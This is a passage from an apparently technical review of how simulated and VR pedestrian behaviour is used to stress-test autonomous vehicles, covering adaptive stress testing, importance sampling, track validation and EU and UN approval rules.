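| | Source of pedestrian behaviour | Control over the encounter | Published scale | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headset studies | Live volunteers | High for the traffic, low for the pedestrian | 572 scenes from 80 people in JaywalkerVR | Volunteers, equipment, space and time |
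| Written rules | The designer, guided by earlier studies | Very high | 533 clips in ARCANE-PedSynth's example dataset | Programming and some computing |
| Training on conflicts | 336 real encounters, plus rewards | High for starting conditions, lower for reactions | 198,157 episodes in VPSCI | Drone footage and 812 hours of computing |
| World models | Patterns in video, or the engineer's layout | High for the scene, unclear for spontaneous reactions | No comparable total | Training a very large model, then computing every scene |

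Nobody has published the cost of producing the same encounter in all four ways, but the methods differ greatly in speed. Pu and colleagues' computer produced 60 times as many episodes in the equivalent of 34 days as the Toronto headset study collected in five months. The comparison changes if we count the people whose decisions are in the data. The Toronto study has 180 and VPSCI has however many people appear in 336 short drone recordings, while ARCANE-PedSynth could generate a million crossings without observing anyone.

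Headset studies are also the only one of the four in which a person can respond to a new situation with behavior that didn't come from a designer, recording or video. This is a major advantage when the vehicle does something unfamiliar, such as flashing a new kind of signal to show pedestrians that it has detected them, because a rule written before the signal existed can't predict how people will react to it.

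Developers can combine these methods. An engineer could record how a volunteer in a headset hesitates and turns back, use that path as part of the layout for a world model, and have the model generate the matching camera and lidar data. Researchers would then know the source of the behaviour and could check it separately from the quality of the images. But the path would be fixed, as in any replay. A simulated pedestrian controlled by a trained model could respond to the car, though the engineer would have to show that real people respond in the same way.

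## Searching simulations for failures and checking them on a test track

Simulators can produce far more pedestrian encounters than anyone could stage, but a competent car handles nearly all of them safely. Engineers therefore use search algorithms to steer simulations towards unsafe encounters. A collision found this way may reveal a fault in the car, or the algorithm may have moved the pedestrian in a way that gave the car no chance to avoid them.

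### How adaptive stress testing works

In adaptive stress testing, an algorithm controls the uncertain parts of a car's surroundings and learns over many simulated runs how to make the car fail. Researchers first used the method on aircraft collision-avoidance systems. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour on an otherwise empty two-lane road.

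At every time step, the algorithm picks six numbers for each pedestrian. Two set the pedestrian's acceleration along and across the road. The other four add errors to the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. The algorithm can therefore make a pedestrian swerve, make the car's measurement of their position wrong, or do both at once.

Each run earns a score, which the algorithm tries to raise:

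- A collision earns 0.
- A run that ends without a collision earns −10,000, minus a further 1,000 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian.
- Every other time step earns −log(1 + M), where M measures how far the algorithm's choices were from the expected ones.

The distance penalty guides the algorithm towards collisions by scoring a near miss better than a wide one. The penalty at each time step favours likely failures over unlikely ones. The worst-scoring collision that Koren and colleagues report lost 161 points, while a run without a collision loses at least 10,000. The algorithm therefore learns first to cause a collision, then to find the one that needs the least unusual events.

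"Likely" here means likely under a very simple model, which assumes that pedestrians keep walking at the same speed in the same direction, with small random changes, whatever the car does. Koren and colleagues chose the size of those changes themselves and left a more realistic model to future work. A collision with a good score may still be extremely rare on a real street.

The formula is also only a rough approximation of probability. Under the model's bell curve, four mild swerves by a pedestrian, each one standard deviation from the expected movement, are about 400 times as likely as a single violent swerve of four standard deviations. But the formula deducts 2.8 points in total for the mild swerves and only 1.6 for the violent one, so the algorithm would rank the less likely sequence higher.

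### Pedestrians who walk into the car

Koren and colleagues tried three starting arrangements. In one, a pedestrian began four metres from the middle of the lane. The algorithm barely had to intervene, because the pedestrian could walk almost straight ahead and reach the car's path at the same moment as the car. The best score was −1.7. The car was at fault because its software did not respond to anyone who had not yet stepped into the road. The remedy was to make it monitor people approaching the kerb.

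When the pedestrian began two metres closer, the algorithm could cause a collision only by turning them towards the car. The best score fell to −52 or below, both in this arrangement and in one with two pedestrians. In one version, the pedestrian almost stopped in the road and then veered sharply into the vehicle. Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian for these collisions and acknowledge that they don't show the car's designer what to improve. The collisions can occur because the scoring gives a collision 0 whoever caused it, and nothing in the pedestrian model makes it avoid the car.

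*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports the same problem in a similar crosswalk test. The car was not at fault in most of the collisions found by the unmodified search. In one, a pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it drove past. In a test with two cars and two pedestrians, the search repeatedly found a case where the leading car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then walked up to it.

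Their remedy used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that calculates the minimum safe distance between two road users from their speeds, reaction times and braking, and specifies how each should respond when the distance becomes unsafe. The modified search counted a collision only if the car had broken these rules for more than a set share of the run. In most of the collisions it found, the car had behaved improperly for over a quarter of the time. In one, sensor errors led the car to drive straight on as a pedestrian walked out in front of it, a failure that is much more useful to an engineer. Corso and colleagues also tried rewarding the search for finding failures that differed from earlier ones.

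These rules cover only what the car does once a collision is close. Under them, a car that drives too fast past a row of parked vans and then brakes perfectly has responded properly, so the search would discard the collision. Waymo's comparison with a human driver after the Santa Monica crash had the same limitation.

*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing methods for industry, still recommends training an adversarial pedestrian with "collision-focused rewards". This is a reasonable way to start looking for faults, but if the reward has no other condition, training is likely to produce the same pedestrians who walk into cars, and an engineer will have to sort through the results.

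### A search on commercial software

The car in both crosswalk studies used the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula for following traffic. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, ran adaptive stress testing on the software of a commercial driverless truck. In their scenario, another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck on a highway, with no pedestrians present. The algorithm could only add errors to the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position.

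With random errors, the car driven by the simple formula crashed in 40 per cent of runs, whereas the car driven by the commercial software never crashed in 2,000 runs. This suggests that the older crosswalk studies tested a car that was unusually easy to crash. The 2,000 crash-free runs alone are weak evidence of safety, because they are compatible with a crash rate as high as about one in 670.

After training, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6 per cent of 300 runs. That figure measures how good the algorithm is at causing crashes and is a poor estimate of how often the truck would crash on a road. Its collisions also tended to be similar. A second method, which repeatedly trained a generative model on the most dangerous runs, caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and required sensor errors that were much more likely to occur.

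Warner and colleagues class four of those nine as unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared. On average, the required braking passed that limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, but another warning sign, a time to collision below 1.5 seconds, appeared 2.24 seconds before impact. A truck that responded to the earlier sign might have avoided some of these crashes. Similarly, a pedestrian collision that nobody could avoid in the last quarter of a second may have been easy to avoid two seconds earlier.

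### Limiting the search to plausible people

A search can also vary only the circumstances and leave the pedestrian's decisions to a model. In *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model*, Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026) used COMMOTIONS, an existing model of how people perceive traffic, decide to cross and move. They created 100 simulated individuals with different characteristics and placed each one near a zebra crossing as a car approached at 30 kilometres per hour. The search could change only how many seconds away the car started, from 6 to 18.

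The measure of danger was the time between one road user passing the point where the two paths cross and the other reaching it. For eight of the 100 individuals, the search found a case in which this gap fell below 1.5 seconds without the individual having to chase the car. Even those eight did not behave dangerously every time, because the model's decisions are partly random.

Wang and colleagues then adjusted the distance at which the car starts an emergency stop. They did this separately with the eight dangerous cases, eight random ones, and eight from an older "jaywalker" model whose pedestrians may dash, freeze or retreat. The table shows how the adjusted cars performed with the 100 individuals.

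| Cases used for adjustment | Average gap | Smallest gap | Runs with sudden braking | Average delay to the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original car) | 2.48 s | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Eight dangerous, human-like | 4.96 s | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Eight random, human-like | 5.32 s | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Eight jaywalkers | 5.52 s | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the exaggerated jaywalkers made the car over-cautious. The car did take longer per encounter, which supports them, but only by 0.13 seconds compared with the original car, and sudden braking still fell by more than half. The comparison also favours the dangerous human-like cases, because the 100 test cases include the eight used for adjustment. A fairer test would use new individuals or real pedestrians.

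The jaywalkers may dash or freeze at implausible rates, but real pedestrians do both. COMMOTIONS also has limits. It was checked partly against people in linked simulators, and this study covered one pedestrian and one car at one crossing. A search confined to such a model will miss any dangerous behaviour the model leaves out.

Simulated pedestrians that behave more like humans may be easier to avoid. COMMOTIONS pedestrians caused no collisions in the study's initial comparison, while CARLA's default pedestrians caused several. The crosswalk model of Wang, Ebel and colleagues also produced fewer collisions than CARLA's default. This could mean that CARLA's default pedestrians are unrealistically reckless, or that the newer ones are unrealistically good at avoiding collisions.

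### From failures to a failure rate

Even a plausible collision does not show how often such collisions would happen. To estimate that, engineers can turn to importance sampling, whose weights fit into one formula:

P(collision) ≈ (1/n) × Σ c(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of simulated runs, and xᵢ is everything that varies in run i, such as when a pedestrian steps out and how fast they move. The value of c is 1 if the run ends in a collision and 0 otherwise. The encounter has probability p in reality and q in the simulation, so its weight is p/q.

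In a toy example with invented numbers, a pedestrian dashes out in one of every million real encounters but in 1,000 of 10,000 simulated ones. Fifty of the simulated encounters end in a collision, and all fifty involve a dash-out.

1. The weight is one millionth divided by one tenth, or 0.00001.
2. The 50 collisions have a combined weight of 0.0005.
3. Dividing by 10,000 runs gives 0.00000005, or 5 collisions in 100 million encounters.

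As with pedestrians who turn back, a tenfold error in the assumed frequency causes a tenfold error in the estimated collision rate. If dash-outs really occur once in 100,000 encounters, the same runs imply 50 collisions in 100 million encounters.

Running more simulations would not reveal the mistake. With a count of 50, random variation makes the estimate uncertain by about 28 per cent either way. A million runs would reduce this to about 3 per cent, but the estimate would still be too low by a factor of ten.

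The details of each dash-out need weights too. Suppose half of the simulated dash-outs happen very close to the car, compared with one tenth of real ones, and all 50 collisions come from those close dash-outs. Each collision should then count a fifth as much, which lowers the estimate to 1 in 100 million.

The estimate also covers only the danger from dash-outs. The other 9,000 simulated encounters in the example were ordinary, each with a weight of about 1.1. A single collision among them would have added roughly one collision per 9,000 encounters to the estimate, more than 2,000 times the contribution of all the dash-outs. Finding no collisions in those 9,000 runs rules out only rates above about one in 3,000. A simulation that concentrates on rare behaviour can thus measure the risk from that behaviour precisely but leave the total risk very uncertain.

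Weighting also cannot make up for behaviour that the simulator never produces. If simulated pedestrians never turn back, q is zero for all encounters in which a pedestrian turns back, and the estimate leaves out collisions in those encounters.

### Dense reinforcement learning

Choosing q well is hard when many road users can act at every moment. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) describes an algorithm that learns q. The surrounding vehicles mostly drive like those in recorded traffic, but at selected moments one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in, with a probability the algorithm learned.

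Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this task because nearly all of the training data contain nothing dangerous, a problem known as the curse of rarity. Feng and colleagues removed the moments when the surrounding vehicles' actions could hardly affect the chance of a crash, which in one experiment were 99.3 per cent of the time steps, and joined up the rest. The algorithm then learned to cause crashes, whereas a version trained on all the data made no progress.

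The researchers also simulated ordinary traffic to check the weighting. On a 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, the car crashed 3.21 times per 1,000 tests in the dangerous traffic and 1.58 times per 10 million in the ordinary traffic. After weighting, the two crash-rate estimates agreed within the precision of the experiment. Reaching a set level of precision took an average of 91,000 tests in the dangerous traffic instead of 190 million in the ordinary traffic, about 2,100 times fewer.

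Feng and colleagues then drove a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware, on a highway track and an urban track in Michigan. The car needed 156 tests on the highway track and 117 on the urban track to reach the same precision. They estimate that ordinary traffic would have taken 25 million and 21 million tests, so the method was more than 100,000 times faster.

The tracks were empty, and a computer sent the car the positions of virtual vehicles by radio. The trial therefore tested the car's planning and steering but not its ability to detect other road users. The virtual traffic also followed a simplified model of driving. The speed-up is an achievement, but it is only in how quickly the method estimates a crash rate in simulated traffic. Whether that rate is right for public roads depends on how closely the traffic model matches real driving.

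These experiments did not include pedestrians. The researchers used large records of ordinary driving to work out how often vehicles change lanes or brake. The method could in principle include pedestrians, but it would need similar records of how often people dash out, stop or turn back, which the public datasets do not provide.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) extended this work in *TeraSim* with a simulator that includes pedestrians and cyclists. Each dangerous behaviour has a triggering condition, an action and a probability. In one example, a pedestrian runs across the road against a red light as the AV approaches on green. Sun and colleagues adjust the probabilities to match real crash statistics.

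Crash statistics are an unreliable basis for estimating how often pedestrians dash into the road because they leave out those who were not hit. If drivers hit one in 100 pedestrians who dash out, dash-outs are 100 times as common as the crashes they cause, but if drivers hit one in 1,000, they are 1,000 times as common. Using the wrong rate would produce the tenfold error in the toy example.

Sun and colleagues estimate that Autoware would crash once every 240 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. They gave the software the exact positions of everyone around it, so sensor errors did not cause the crashes. Autoware's planning may be that poor, or the simulated traffic may be more dangerous than real traffic, and there is no way to tell without road data. The estimate also combines all kinds of crash, so it gives no separate risk for pedestrians.

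### Taking simulated pedestrians to a track

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) uses "false alarms" for simulated failures that do not happen in reality, and "false confidence" for the result of a simulation that misses real failures. Researchers have to run matching tests with a real vehicle to measure either.

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) searched simulations of a pedestrian crossing for failures and checked them on a test track. They built a detailed virtual copy of part of a test facility in Concord, California. A car turned right at an intersection as a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating and how long the pause lasted.

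The researchers simulated 1,294 versions of a pedestrian encounter and called a run unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. About 2 per cent were unsafe. They then tested seven of the versions in 23 runs on the track, using a Lincoln MKZ with the Apollo driving software and a pedestrian dummy.

| Result in simulation | Versions tested | Track runs | Safe on the track | Unsafe on the track |
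|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Safe, but with settings close to unsafe ones | 3 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

On the track, five of the eight runs that were unsafe in simulation were unsafe again (62.5 per cent), and 14 of the 15 safe runs were safe again (93.3 per cent). One of the five unsafe runs was an actual collision. Unsafe runs were rare in the simulation, so this is good evidence that the search found encounters worth trying on a track.

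The percentages are very uncertain. Five out of eight would be compatible with a true share from about 24 to 91 per cent even if all the runs were independent, which they were not, because the researchers repeated each version several times. They also chose the versions deliberately, leaving out one group of unsafe cases that the track equipment could not easily reproduce. Five safe runs out of five do not rule out a fairly high failure rate among the versions that looked clearly safe.

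Replaying the track recordings suggested why the car had failed in the six unsafe runs. In four, it switched back and forth between giving way and going first. In one, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around it. In the run that ended in a collision, it failed to detect the dummy for at least a second before impact. Fremont and colleagues used a January 2019 version of Apollo, so these faults are weak evidence about current AVs.

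#### Why the track and the simulator disagreed

In one version, the car and pedestrian stayed 5.85 metres apart in simulation but came within 1.94 metres of each other on the track. In another, the minimum distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five track runs.

Part of the difference came from the equipment. A motor pulled the dummy across the road on a platform, but it could not start automatically at a set time or distance, so someone had to watch a countdown and start it by hand. Errors in the car's satellite positioning could also change its starting point. Fremont and colleagues suspect that the simulated lidar, which returned fewer points than the real one, and the different computers running Apollo contributed too.

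To separate these causes, the researchers measured the timing of four track runs and simulated each run again five times with the measured values. The simulated and real paths looked broadly similar, but the simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope. The five simulations of each run also differed from one another, although the settings were identical and the simulator gives repeatable results. The variation must therefore have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. A single simulated pass or failure may be partly due to chance, so engineers should repeat the simulation before they book a track.

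Setting up the track tests took eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took another half day, so testing 1,294 versions this way would be impractical.

#### What a dummy cannot do

The dummy is designed to look like a person to a car's sensors, but it moves as programmed, whatever the car does. Before the collision, the car braked, then repeatedly crept forward while the dummy stood hesitating. A person might have stepped back, hurried across, or waved the car on. Any of these could have prevented the collision, or caused a different one if the car had moved at the same moment.

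This also limits what the match between the simulation and track results can show. The simulated pedestrian and the dummy both followed the researchers' script, so the trial compared the car's sensors, software and movements in the two settings. The results could have matched just as well even if no pedestrian would ever do what the script described.

Feng and colleagues' method of showing virtual vehicles to a real car suggests a possible solution. A volunteer in a headset could control a virtual pedestrian and react to the real car from a safe distance. Unlike a dummy, the volunteer could change their mind, though their behaviour might still differ from behaviour on a real street.

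### More recent trials

*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports a trial with an unnamed real vehicle on a closed road. The researchers recreated a generated scenario in which a pedestrian suddenly emerges from behind an obstruction, and ran it 15 times. The vehicle reacted too late in 11 of the runs, even though the researchers had limited its speed for safety.

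The paper calls these results "definitive" evidence that its scenarios reveal physical risks and are not just products of the simulation. The results do show that this vehicle had trouble with a pedestrian who appeared suddenly. But the researchers report no track runs of scenarios that the vehicle had passed in simulation, so the trial does not show that the simulator can be used to separate dangerous encounters from safe ones. An engineer could also have thought of this scenario without a search algorithm. Fremont and colleagues' trial is older and used outdated software, but it was better designed to compare simulation with reality because it included both safe and unsafe cases.

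Small vehicles make such comparisons cheaper. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) tested two kinds of driving software on a small indoor vehicle with a real camera and lidar. The study compared full simulation, two mixtures of real and virtual testing, and fully real tests, and identified conditions under which failures in one type of test did not carry over to another. A model car's brakes and sensors differ from those of a full-size car, so engineers would have to check whether the same conditions matter on a road.

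Only some studies of the gap between simulated and real driving tests check whether the car passes and fails the same tests in both settings. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of this gap. Although 94 per cent reported some kind of measurement or validation, only 61 studies used more than one of the main types of measure, which cover sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A study that measures only sensor data might show that camera images of a simulated pedestrian are realistic without showing whether a car that hits the simulated pedestrian would hit a real one.

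## When unusual simulated behaviour counts as real risk

Suppose a simulated car hits a pedestrian who stops in the middle of the road, and the real car hits a dummy that does the same in a track test. The car has a weakness, but the danger this adds on real streets depends on how often people stop in front of such a car and how badly the collisions would injure them.

### Exposure, collision and severity

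The risk from one kind of encounter is the product of three quantities:

Risk per mile = exposure × chance of collision in the encounter × severity of the collision

Exposure here means encounters per mile, and severity can be measured as the chance that a collision causes serious injury. The figures in the table are invented.

| Encounter | Exposure | Chance of collision | Chance of serious injury in a collision | Serious injuries |
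|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult turns back in mid-road | 1 per 100,000 miles | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 per billion miles |
| Child runs out between vehicles | 1 per million miles | 1 in 50 | 1 in 5 | 4 per billion miles |

The child's encounter is ten times rarer but adds four times as much risk.

Engineers need different evidence for each quantity. Severity depends heavily on impact speed, which a simulator can supply and crash records can link to injury. The chance of collision depends on both the pedestrian and the car, and VR can help with the pedestrian's part. Suppose that 70 per cent of people who have stepped out in front of a car keep walking, 20 per cent stop and 10 per cent turn back. If the car hits 0.1 per cent of those who keep walking, 0.5 per cent of those who stop and 2 per cent of those who turn back, the overall chance of collision is 0.37 per cent. If people turned back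 twice as often in VR as they do on real roads, and correspondingly fewer kept walking, the estimate would rise to 0.56 per cent. This is a serious error, but a guess about exposure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

Headset studies cannot show how often a car will meet someone who wants to cross. Weng and colleagues told volunteers to walk to coloured squares on the virtual ground, so everyone had a reason to cross, while most people a car passes on the pavement have none. Some volunteers complained that they could not decide where and when to start. The researchers suggest giving people an errand instead, such as posting a letter, which would let them choose between a crosswalk and a short cut. However, the experimenters would still be giving them a reason to cross by placing the letterbox on the other side of the road.

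The point at which the encounter begins also matters. If it begins with a person standing at the kerb as a car approaches, stepping out is part of the person's response, and volunteers told to cross will do it far too often. If it begins with the first step into the road, stepping out is part of exposure, and the headset only has to reproduce what happens next. The later starting point suits VR much better, but it requires roadside cameras or fleet logs to supply the number of first steps per mile. These data should preferably come from near driverless cars, because people may step out more often once they learn that these cars stop.

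### The edge-case defence

Weng and colleagues defend the odd behaviour of people wearing their headsets by arguing that real edge cases can feel unreal too. The jaywalkers they filmed by drone waited for a sufficient gap, but some people do cross busy roads, and anyone who cannot find a gap in both directions at once has to stop in the middle. A car needs to cope with these risk-takers. A VR path is therefore not unrealistic just because an outsider can tell it from a real one.

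Each of these statements is true. The drone footage is only weak evidence against them, because even after seeing seven careful jaywalkers, as many as 35 per cent of jaywalkers on that street could still be careless.

Under this defence, no answer from the survey respondents could have counted against the VR method. When respondents mistook a VR path for a real one, Weng and colleagues took this as evidence that VR evokes genuine behaviour. When respondents recognised the VR path, the researchers replied that it might show a rare but real kind of pedestrian. The same reasoning could be used to accept data from a faulty headset that made every volunteer wander into traffic, because real pedestrians have sometimes done so.

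The data are valid only if these volunteers would have acted this way in front of the same traffic on a real road. The defence supports a much weaker claim, that somebody on a real street might act this way, which is true of nearly any movement a person can make.

The virtual street was busier than the real one, so volunteers may have crossed close to cars because they had little choice. In that case, the recordings may be perfectly usable. But the lack of danger could also have made the volunteers too bold, or the headset's narrow view could have made them react at the wrong moment, and the recordings would then misrepresent how pedestrians behave on a real street.

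Two minor features of the simulation may also have contributed to the unusual behaviour. The virtual cars had no drivers for volunteers to make eye contact with, and parked cars slid aside when volunteers bumped into them.

### A matched-traffic experiment

Researchers could separate these explanations by filming one street at quiet and busy times and tracking every vehicle and pedestrian. They would then build a virtual copy of the street and replay the recorded traffic to people in headsets. Because replayed cars cannot react, the researchers would use only stretches of film in which no vehicle slowed for a pedestrian. The volunteers should resemble the people on film, and the simplest approach is to recruit jaywalkers from that street.

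If volunteers wait for gaps when traffic is quiet, as the filmed jaywalkers do, and stop mid-road in busy traffic about as often as filmed people do, then traffic explains the original difference and VR has passed a real test. If they often stop mid-road even when traffic is quiet, something else must explain the difference.

Further trials on a closed road could then distinguish the headset from the lack of danger. As in the experiment near Munich, volunteers would step forward at the kerb to signal that they would cross, without entering the lane. They would do this under three conditions:

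1. Watching real cars with the naked eye.
2. Watching real cars through a headset that shows the surroundings by camera.
3. Wearing the same headset on the same road, with virtual cars drawn into the view.

If volunteers behave differently when they put on the headset while the cars are still real, the difference would show the effect of the headset's weight and narrow view. If their behaviour changes again when virtual cars replace the real ones, that would suggest that the missing danger matters, although virtual cars may also look less solid, which could also affect their behaviour. The trial would probably underestimate the effect of fear, because volunteers who never enter the lane are not in much danger even from real cars.

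The researchers would have to state beforehand how large a difference they would accept. Suppose 5 per cent of filmed jaywalkers stop in mid-road, and the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that share in VR. They would need about 430 people in each setting, crossing once each. Weng and colleagues filmed seven jaywalkers an hour, so this would take more than 60 hours of footage for each level of traffic. That is a lot of drone filming for a university group, but it would cost very little compared with running a test fleet.

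If people in VR stopped twice as often as people filmed on the street, it would be wrong to dismiss the extra stops as edge cases, because the street footage includes risk-takers too.

### Possible, plausible or frequent

An engineer looking for faults does not need to wait for that experiment, because the behaviour only has to be possible. A volunteer's path needs little checking, since a person actually walked it. The edge-case defence is therefore right about fault-finding. Pedestrians controlled by a search algorithm need more checking, because the algorithm may make them accelerate or turn faster than a human body can.

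Training requires plausible responses. Half the clips could show people stopping in mid-road, as long as they stop when real people would. But if volunteers stopped because the headset hid a car until late, a prediction model would learn to expect a stop where a real pedestrian, who had seen the car all along, would keep walking. The matched-traffic experiment would help show whether the recordings are suitable for training. A developer should also test the trained model on real scenes, including ordinary ones, because the predictions of Mukoya and colleagues' model worsened so much on those.

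To estimate risk, engineers also need to know how often these encounters occur in real traffic. Even if the matched-traffic experiment fully succeeded, it would show only how pedestrians respond on one street, so the importance-sampling weights would still depend on exposure data from other sources.

### Testing behaviour that seems implausible

There is a good case for testing some behaviour that hardly anybody expects, because people are poor judges of what cannot happen. A test in which another car throws a pedestrian into the robotaxi's path would have seemed far-fetched before the San Francisco crash. Simulated tests also take little computer time. Generating Pu and colleagues' right-turn encounters took less than 15 seconds per episode, including discarded runs.

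Unrealistic pedestrian behaviour in a simulation can also reveal a fault that matters in ordinary traffic. Almost nobody walks backwards across a whole road, but software that loses track of a simulated pedestrian doing so might also lose track of a real one who takes two steps back from an approaching car.

The main drawback of treating an unusual simulated behaviour as a real risk is the change it requires in how the car drives. Suppose a car can brake at 6 metres per second squared, after a delay of a quarter of a second. From 50 kilometres per hour, it needs 19.5 metres to stop. To stop within five metres, it can travel no faster than 23 kilometres per hour, or 14 miles per hour. To be ready for anyone to leap into the road five metres ahead, it would therefore have to pass every pedestrian near the kerb at that speed or less. This could be the right speed outside a school at drop-off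 time, but on every street it would make the service very slow. A car that instead brakes hard whenever somebody makes a slight sudden movement may hurt its passengers or cause the driver behind to hit it.

Engineers' time is limited too, and a team that spends months on pedestrians who chase cars may be neglecting children who run out and adults who turn back. In the invented example above, halving the chance of hitting a child who runs out would prevent two serious injuries per billion miles, while eliminating every collision with adults who turn back would prevent only one.

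Caution alone justifies some repairs but not others. A repair that only removes an error, such as forgetting where an object was when its classification changes, has no downside on ordinary streets, so the team can make it even if the test was unrealistic. A repair that changes when the car slows or brakes will have some downside around every ordinary pedestrian, so the team needs evidence of how often the simulated behaviour occurs in reality.

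### "Reasonably foreseeable" pedestrians in EU law

Regulators also have to decide which behaviour a car must handle. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's rules for approving driverless vehicles, defines critical scenarios partly through edge cases, such as "unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability of occurrence". The vehicle must handle every critical scenario that is "reasonably foreseeable" in the conditions it is designed for. A scenario can therefore be both very rare and foreseeable, like a child running out from a queue of cars near a school. The regulation's list of definitions does not include "reasonably foreseeable", which leaves manufacturers and approval authorities to argue about the harder cases.

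A vehicle travelling at up to 60 kilometres per hour in towns or on rural roads must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 kilometres per hour. This limit is low, since people at the real crossing in the 2023 comparison with VR averaged 5.3 kilometres per hour. If someone crosses faster and the vehicle can no longer avoid them, it may concentrate on reducing the harm, but only if the manufacturer can show that this makes people safer.

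When something hides the pedestrian, EU law requires the vehicle to slow by at least 20 kilometres per hour before impact. Waymo says its car in Santa Monica slowed by at least 11 miles per hour (about 18 kilometres per hour), close to the EU minimum, although EU law did not apply there. If the requirement is taken literally, no car could meet it for a child who appears one metre ahead. Under the regulation, the tests of Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, can serve as guidance on the details.

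The minimum track tests for collision avoidance include a pedestrian dummy that stands in the lane, crosses at 5 kilometres per hour, walks along the lane or swerves within it. The crossing test can include a ball or a shopping bag. None of the listed dummies runs, hesitates or turns back, though the authority can add tests.

Manufacturers must also generate their own critical scenarios and support their assumptions with evidence, such as crash records or data they have collected. The values they choose "shouldn't be limited to values already observed in documented data bases". This is the clearest legal support for simulating pedestrian behaviour that no driving log contains. The manufacturer still has to justify treating a simulated movement as foreseeable, and a headset study with matched traffic could be part of that justification.

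The regulation also requires the manufacturer to show that the vehicle does not increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. VR evidence is more useful for the scenario target. Overall risk depends on how often the vehicle meets each kind of encounter. Within one scenario, that frequency largely cancels out of the comparison as long as human drivers would meet the encounter equally often, so the result depends on how people react and whether the car hits them. The scenario target also guards against a good fleet average that hides consistent failure in a rare encounter.

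The regulation's example of an overall target is one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, well below the American rate of about 1.1. Demonstrating that rate by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or more than five years for 1,500 vehicles driving ten hours a day. Manufacturers seeking approval for a new vehicle therefore have to rely largely on other evidence, including simulation.

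The figure of 1,500 is the yearly limit on registrations of each type of driverless vehicle under the EU's small-series scheme, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). This amendment, in force since March 2026, makes unlimited numbers possible only for vehicles that park themselves. In car parks, these vehicles must avoid all collisions with people crossing their path and may not exceed 30 kilometres per hour. The collision rule does not depend on a judgement about how pedestrians behave, but it makes the choice of speed very important. With the braking assumed above, a car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour still needs almost eight metres to stop.

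### Credible simulators

EU law allows simulation, particularly for scenarios that are difficult to run on a track or a road, but an authority cannot approve a vehicle on simulation alone. The manufacturer must show that its simulator is valid for the scenario and that the results correspond to physical tests. The manufacturer must also document the simulator's assumptions, limits and sources of uncertainty, and allow a safety margin if the results are uncertain. The authority may run its own physical tests.

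These checks are much better suited to the car than to the pedestrian. The regulation lists "road user interaction" among the parts of a simulator that a manufacturer may validate, along with sensors, steering and brakes, but it does not require separate validation of each part. The suggested measures include detection rates, speeds and the moment when braking begins. A manufacturer could closely match the simulator to track tests with a dummy on all of these measures and still learn nothing about whether a person would have walked in front of the car.

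The regulation's definitions cover simulations with a human driver, but not those with a pedestrian in a headset. It also requires that manufacturers can rerun simulations with random elements and get identical results. They can do this with a software pedestrian by saving the random numbers, but a volunteer will never cross in exactly the same way twice. Replaying the volunteer's recorded path would satisfy the requirement but remove the person's ability to react. Because the simulator has to be fit for its purpose, an authority could still ask for evidence about human behaviour, and probably should for rare pedestrian encounters.

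### The UN rules and the US position

The new UN rules rely less on fixed tests and more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after launch, and a safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough). A co-chair of the group that drafted the rules described this approach in the meeting reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Regulators will audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, is also built around a safety case and sets no pass mark for driving tests.

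The UN rules come in two versions. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) reports that the UN body adopted one, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, on 24 June 2026, and that countries still have to write it into their own law. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and is not yet in force. Participating countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, according to the United Nations (2026), and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. It can therefore take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest.

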